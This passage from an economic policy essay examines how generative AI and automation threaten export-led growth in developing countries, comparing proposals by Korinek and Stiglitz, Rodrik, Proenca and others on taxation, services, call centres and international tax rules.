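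Hidalgo and Micco study computerization, and the other studies measure the effects of industrial robots, most of them installed before 2020. None measures the effects of today's AI, which does different tasks, such as drafting emails and writing code. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns against applying such estimates to other countries or to future humanoid robots. It cites Japanese research in which cheaper robots increased employment in the industries that adopted them, because those industries grew. The Mexican studies show that automation in one country can hurt workers in another, as Korinek and Stiglitz's argument requires, but we can't use them to estimate how large the effect of AI will be.

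### Office work first

Korinek and Stiglitz worried most about unskilled workers, because earlier machines had mostly taken over routine tasks. Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, has started with other kinds of work. The World Bank estimates that it could automate about 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income ones. AI could assist with another 16.2 percent of jobs in the poorer group.

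The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the press release for the report, describes the 4.5 percent as jobs "at risk". The report calls them "amenable to automation", which is more accurate because the underlying scores measure whether generative AI could technically do the tasks in each occupation, not whether an employer will find it worthwhile.

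So far, service exports are under the most pressure, and a call center in Manila looks more vulnerable today than a garment factory in Dhaka. After the release of ChatGPT, job postings by South Asian firms fell by 1.6 percent, with larger falls at firms that had more international connections. Monthly listings for the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace fell by about 20 percent. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries dropped by 39 percent in 2025. But other studies find that AI has increased outsourcing or left it unchanged, so the World Bank treats the question as open.

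In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, software that does skilled work cheaply could benefit unskilled workers, such as those in a garment factory. The model counts skilled workers' training as capital, so the software acts like extra capital and raises the unskilled wage, as long as it does not also do unskilled tasks. The gain would shrink if displaced office workers began competing for unskilled jobs.

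The 4.5 percent figure describes what AI could do to jobs inside poor countries, so it doesn't show that factory exports are safe. Exporters compete with the cheapest producer anywhere, and a country with no exposed jobs could still lose its customers to an automated plant in Ohio.

In its report, the World Bank lists Ethiopia and Viet Nam among the countries whose export jobs are least exposed to AI, and expects only a modest effect on employment there. But it also expects AI to shift comparative advantage toward capital-rich countries, and says that robots able to do complex tasks could make cheap labor less of an advantage. On the other hand, AI may cut the cost of customs paperwork, translation and finding buyers. The report cites a World Trade Organization estimate that AI could raise world trade by 34 to 37 percent by 2040.

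Low exposure may not last, either, and a government that builds an industrial park now will still be paying for it in 2035. In the scenario the World Bank considers most likely, AI spreads slowly to new occupations, and a quarter of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are exposed by 2035. In a second scenario, AI becomes able to do routine physical work, and more than half of jobs are exposed, including many in factories and on farms. Exposed jobs include those AI would help with as well as those it would replace, but the second scenario is much closer to the world Korinek and Stiglitz had in mind.

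## What the authors propose, and the rival plans

Korinek and Stiglitz want poor countries to replace factory exports with several sources of growth at once, and to use taxes and public spending to keep up demand for workers. They also want new international rules, because a poor country's government has no authority over most of the people who would profit from AI.

### Taxes, public jobs and basic income

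Governments tax labor more heavily than other sources of income. Labor-saving technology shrinks that tax base just as more people need help, so Korinek and Stiglitz would shift taxation toward rents, the income people get from owning something scarce. Land is the standard example, since taxing it does not reduce its supply. They would also tax monopoly profits and pollution. Collecting any tax is hard where most businesses are informal, but digital platforms leave records. A ride-hailing app, for example, logs trips that a taxi driver paid in cash could hide from the tax office.

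In their own model, however, the poor country owns no capital, so automation gives nobody there a windfall to tax. The proposal offers more to a country with valuable land or profitable firms of its own.

Because poor countries have limited room to redistribute, Korinek and Stiglitz put more weight on raising what people earn. A government that builds roads or pays for health care and care of the elderly hires unskilled workers, which raises their wages, and many of the benefits go to the poor. They say this spending may also be easier to target than cash transfers and less open to corruption, which seems right for clinics and schools but less so for road contracts.

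Korinek and Stiglitz prefer jobs to a universal basic income for much the same reason. A basic income might make sense once labor is redundant, they write, but for now there is plenty of useful work and plenty of people who want it, and governments should step in where markets fail to match the two. They also ask supporters of a universal basic income to cover everyone in the world, including people whose governments could never afford the payments. For the long run, they suggest that companies that take public aid or build on publicly funded research give some of their shares to a national fund owned by all citizens.

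### Technology that needs workers

Poor countries mostly adopt technology that others have invented, so Korinek and Stiglitz want them to steer adoption. A government would favor methods that use more labor, help firms adapt them to local conditions, and apply the same preference when choosing foreign investors. Firms won't steer adoption this way on their own, because a firm choosing a machine ignores what other firms could learn from its choice, and market prices don't reflect the value of a fair distribution of income.

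Rich countries also influence which machines get developed. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that low interest rates and tax breaks for capital have made automation artificially cheap there. They cite the economist Lant Pritchett, who argues that limits on migration also keep unskilled wages high in rich countries, so inventors work on automating tasks that people elsewhere would gladly do for much less. Once developed, such a machine can spread to poor countries at little extra cost.

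Steering should work best where foreign competition is weakest. A government can encourage clinics to adopt tools that help nurses, but if it pushes a garment exporter toward hand sewing, a more automated rival abroad may take its orders.

It is also unclear which kinds of AI count as labor-using in a poor country. The usual advice in rich countries is to build tools that assist workers instead of replacing them. Daniel Björkegren objects in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* (2026) that fewer than 10 percent of workers in low- and middle-income countries do skilled knowledge work, compared with 41 percent in high-income countries. Tools that assist these workers therefore mostly benefit rich countries. Software that did the whole job might help a small manufacturer who could never have hired a designer or marketing team, although an expert would probably still have to check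 the results. If Björkegren is right, a rule against automating office work could hold back the unskilled workers it is meant to protect.

In the 2021 paper, the authors expect AI to help in farming, among other areas. Algorithms can advise farmers on their own crops, soil and weather, and online markets can weaken the middlemen who take much of the profit. The authors want governments to spread these tools through extension services, which once brought new methods to American farmers. But in *A New Growth Strategy for Developing Nations*, Stiglitz and Rodrik doubt that farms can employ more people, since most new farm technology saves labor and farm employment has historically fallen as productivity rose. More productive farms would raise incomes, but the people leaving them would still need other work, most likely in services.

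### The test in Philippine call centers

Exported services can bring in foreign exchange and teach firms new skills, much as factories did. Korinek and Stiglitz mention call centers, image labeling for AI companies, medical tourism and retirees who move to warmer countries. They concede that any service a company can outsource may also be easier to automate. Automation has affected tourism less, but pandemics have hurt it.

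According to AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*, several African governments have already taken this route, focusing on outsourcing, financial technology and IT instead of copying East Asia's factories, partly because remote work for foreign companies pays two to four times as much as manufacturing.

The Philippines made this bet early, and its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025. Employment was still growing in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), although entry-level openings were a concern. In June, the contact centers' own association put their full-time staff at 1.68 million, up 4 percent, as Ayeng reported in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026).

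So the collapse that many people predicted has not happened. But job growth is slowing even as export revenue keeps rising, according to Ammachchi's *The Philippine Paradox* (2026). In July the industry association cut its 2028 forecasts for both revenue and jobs, the Manila newspaper 菲律宾商报 reported. The association now expects 2028 revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion (Quiambao, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*, 2026), which is growth of roughly 3 to 8 percent a year from the 2025 level. Its outgoing head, Jack Madrid, says its strategy has moved from adding staff to building AI skills and doing more valuable work, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026).

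Revenue growing faster than employment could mean that Filipino workers are moving up to better jobs, as South Korean workers did, or that software is taking over the simplest calls, or both. Either way, the slowdown matters more to a newcomer such as Kenya or Ghana, which would have to start with the simple work.

Even a successful industry of this kind employs few people. Amirapu and Subramanian calculate that in India, the best-known success, skilled, tradable sectors employed less than 2.5 percent of workers in 2024. On these numbers, such exports could hardly be more than one source of growth among several, which is how Korinek and Stiglitz list them.

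### Green investment and local services

By 2024 Stiglitz had turned, with Rodrik, to two other sources of growth. The first is the green transition. Using work by Vera Songwe, Nicholas Stern and Amar Bhattacharya, Rodrik and Stiglitz estimate that developing countries other than China need to invest an additional 2 percent of GDP a year by 2025 and 4 percent by 2030. If four dollars of capital produce one dollar of yearly output, this investment would add between 0.5 and 1 percentage point to annual growth while it lasted. They expect about half the money to come from abroad, and admit that creditors and international lenders would have to act together to make this possible, at a time when many poor countries can't borrow at all.

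Rodrik and Stiglitz doubt that green investment would create enough jobs, so they also look to non-traded services, such as shops, restaurants, transport and care. Most people who leave farming in developing countries already end up in these jobs, usually in tiny informal businesses. Rodrik and Stiglitz accept that most of these businesses will never become very productive. They want governments to help the ambitious ones grow, encourage large service companies to hire less-skilled workers, and invest in technology that lets such workers do more.

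Their examples are modest. In 2018 the Indian state of Haryana eased its rules for the ride-hailing companies Ola and Uber and helped them recruit unemployed young people as drivers. The partnership reportedly created more than 44,000 jobs in under a year. In Bogotá, a social enterprise called Agruppa pooled orders from street vendors of fruit and vegetables, bought in bulk from growers, and delivered to the vendors, who had been getting up at 4:30 a.m. to travel to the wholesale market. Agruppa closed because it could not grow fast enough. In India, software helps community health workers plan their visits and look up advice.

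Rodrik and Stiglitz don't expect this strategy to match East Asian growth even if it goes well. Service methods are harder to copy from abroad than factory methods. A shirt factory can also keep expanding by selling to foreigners, while restaurants depend on local customers and can grow only as fast as incomes in the rest of the economy. But Rodrik and Stiglitz expect the gains to reach poor people more directly.

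### Can shops and restaurants become productive?

Amirapu and Subramanian think the ceiling is lower still. Finance and telecommunications can become far more productive, but they hire skilled people. Retail and caregiving hire unskilled people but have little room for productivity growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect and often illustrate it with a haircut, which takes about as long as it did a century ago. Construction and tourism might do better, but mostly by adopting machines that replace workers. They therefore see no reason to expect technology to eliminate factory jobs but spare those in local services.

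Rodrik (2026), in *The Quiet Revolution in Services*, answers this line of argument without naming Korinek and Stiglitz. Between 2000 and 2024, US labor productivity grew by an average of 3 percent a year in restaurants and other food services, 2.9 percent in retail, 2.1 percent in hotels and other accommodation, and 4.4 percent in wholesale trade, compared with 0.2 percent in manufacturing. At those rates, productivity roughly doubled in retail and rose by about 5 percent in manufacturing.

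These figures are strong evidence against the claim that such services cannot become more productive. The objection is also that they cannot do so while hiring millions of new workers, which the figures don't disprove. The figures also come from a rich country, where large chains with advanced logistics replaced many small shops.

Rodrik has some evidence from poorer countries. He cites a 2025 IMF report that found an extra worker in India now adds more output in services than in manufacturing, partly because manufacturing productivity has stalled. In Colombia, the discount chains D1 and Ara buy from hundreds of local suppliers, and research links the chains to higher formal employment in manufacturing and farming, with no harm to overall employment. In Brazil, the delivery company iFood gives 400,000 restaurants financial and logistical tools as well as customers. Rodrik warns that such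 companies may keep the gains for themselves unless competition policy and organized workers restrain them. He thinks Uber drivers and Amazon warehouse workers in the United States have lost out in this way.

Karthik Tadepalli, a former development economist who now works on AI safety, objects in *Six takes on AI and global development* (2026) that transport and retail can't grow without manufacturing, because they need goods to carry and sell. The Colombian discount chains suggest that growth in retail can create demand for local factories. But a country could also fill its shops with imports, and then it would need foreign exchange, which local services rarely earn.

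### When the software comes from abroad

AI makes the shortage of foreign exchange worse if local firms rent it from foreign companies. Levy Yeyati captures this in an equation for national income, E, when trade balances and all the AI agents are foreign:

E = (1 − μ_T)Y_T / (γ_T + γ_N μ_N)

Y_T is the output of the tradable sector, which includes exporters. Households spend a share γ_T of their budget on tradable goods and a share γ_N on local services that can use agents. The two μ terms are the shares of revenue that tradable firms and local service firms pay to foreign suppliers. A higher μ_N means more of each dollar spent at home goes abroad.

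In the Brazilian accounts he uses, γ_T is 0.364 and γ_N is 0.354. If local service firms hand a quarter of their tasks to foreign agents and exporters use none, about 12 percent of the service firms' revenue goes abroad, and tradable output has to grow by 12 percent to keep national income unchanged. If wages have already fallen to the lowest level workers will accept, that growth doesn't happen automatically, and income drops by about 11 percent.

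The thresholds he derives from the same accounts can be expressed as prices. At the wage floor, more AI in local services raises the country's value added (at constant prices) only if an agent costs less than about 15 percent of what a worker would cost for the same task. The threshold is this low because displaced workers find no other paid work, so the country loses their output and also pays for the agent. For exporters, the threshold is about 66 percent. A supplier with enough bargaining power to keep 20 percent of the saving charges at least 20 percent of the worker's cost, even if running the agent costs it nothing. With Mexican accounts, the thresholds are 17 percent for local services and 45 percent for exporters.

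These results would change if displaced workers found other jobs, because cheaper local services would then raise production. Levy Yeyati also places health, education and personal care in a sector that agents cannot enter, so the warning does not cover much of the care work that Rodrik and Stiglitz have in mind. The warning applies to services such as accounting and customer support for local clients, when software does the whole task.

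Dependence may also grow over time. If a country stops training its own accountants, returning to human work gets more expensive, and the supplier can raise its price when the contract is renewed. A rival supplier limits how much it can charge. The World Bank likewise advises developing countries to avoid relying on any single provider.

### Buying the machines

Rafael Proenca, whom Korinek and Stiglitz thank in their 2021 paper, accepts their diagnosis but recommends something quite different. In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (2026), he assumes that AI will speed up growth in rich countries and asks what poor ones should do next. He describes a scenario close to the worst case, in which poor countries lose both exports and investment to rich ones. Software that does office work brings little to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which lacks roads, trucks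 and medicine and where most people farm.

Proenca wants governments to help local firms acquire as many AI-equipped machines as possible. Governments would find out what stops each kind of firm from investing and remove the obstacle, so that new machines raise incomes and higher incomes pay for more machines. Korinek and Stiglitz would steer firms toward technology that needs workers, while Proenca cares more about who owns the technology. Korinek and Stiglitz's model gives his view some support, because in it a country with enough capital per worker gains from automation.

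A poor country that always adopts AI a few years late would fall further behind in income if growth in the leading countries sped up. In an earlier post for Coefficient Giving, he compared poor countries to a cyclist thirty seconds behind the leader. When the leader reaches a downhill stretch, the delay stays the same but the distance grows.

Paying for the machines is the main obstacle. Tadepalli, who admires the plan, notes that poor countries would have to borrow abroad or draw on their own citizens' savings to buy machines such as self-driving tractors and warehouse robots. East Asian governments used domestic savings, holding down the interest paid to savers so that firms could borrow cheaply. Borrowing abroad may get harder, since Tadepalli expects AI investment to push up interest rates worldwide and perhaps set off debt crises. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries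 Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* says high public debt already leaves many governments little room for expensive AI policies. It recommends better governance and conditions that encourage businesses to adopt AI.

The plan would also give up the widely shared wages that helped make East Asian growth popular. Textile factories employed large numbers of people, so income spread without much help from the tax system, whereas the income from robots would go to their owners. Tadepalli is not confident that poor countries' governments would share the proceeds, and fears that some would neglect citizens whose work they no longer needed. The national fund that Korinek and Stiglitz suggest could help spread the income from robots if it held shares in the firms that own them.

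### Taxing companies across borders

A tax on monopoly profits raises little if the monopolist records its profits in another country, which multinationals can do through the prices their subsidiaries charge one another. Korinek and Stiglitz propose adding up a company's worldwide profits and dividing them among countries by a formula, with a minimum tax rate to stop governments from undercutting each other. A formula based only on sales is hard to manipulate, but it could shortchange poor countries.

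Governments soon moved partway toward this. In October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed through the OECD on a 15 percent minimum tax for large multinationals, and on a plan to give a share of the very largest companies' profits to the countries where those companies sell their products. Many countries have since enacted the minimum tax. The profit-sharing plan, which is closer to the formula Korinek and Stiglitz favor, needed a treaty, but negotiators missed their June 2024 deadline for signing one.

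On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force in the United States. A year later the OECD's negotiating group agreed to exempt US-based multinationals from the rules that let other countries tax their undertaxed profits elsewhere. A developing country can still apply the minimum rate to profits that an American company reports there, but that doesn't help much when the company reports its profits somewhere else.

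Developing countries, led by African governments, have meanwhile taken the issue to the United Nations, where each country has one vote. Talks on a UN tax convention began in 2025, and the United States walked out at the start. The negotiators are due to deliver a text in 2027, which would bind only the countries that join the convention.

### Why would rich countries agree?

The paper's other global proposals would also reduce the profits of companies in rich countries. Korinek and Stiglitz want developing countries to set up a joint competition authority, since some technology companies are worth more than a poor country's GDP and their home governments share in the profits. They also want shorter patents in poor countries, arguing that inventors earn most of their reward in rich ones. Shorter patents would do less for AI than for medicine, because a company can keep an algorithm secret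 without a patent. Korinek and Stiglitz would therefore also require companies to disclose certain key algorithms. Finally, they want developing countries to bargain together over data rules before trade agreements lock in rules that favor the technology companies.

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that rich countries have a selfish reason to support their proposals. Globalization benefited the United States greatly overall but caused a strong political backlash, partly because the government did not compensate the people who lost. They expect an even greater backlash in poor countries if people there come to see world trade as a way for foreigners to extract money from them. They add that the rules for AI are not yet settled, and that rich countries dominate some international institutions less than they used to.

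This argument weakens in the scenario the authors fear most, in which AI lets rich countries do without poor countries' labor and many of their raw materials. Rich countries would then lose less if poor countries turned away from trade. They would still lose customers, but poor customers spend little. Nothing in American corporate tax policy since 2025 suggests that fear of such a backlash has much influence on policymakers.

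The competition authority and the common data rules depend less on rich countries' consent. Developing countries could start work on both by themselves, as European countries did when they gave the European Union power over competition. They would have to keep cooperating even though each would have a reason to offer technology companies a better deal than its neighbors.
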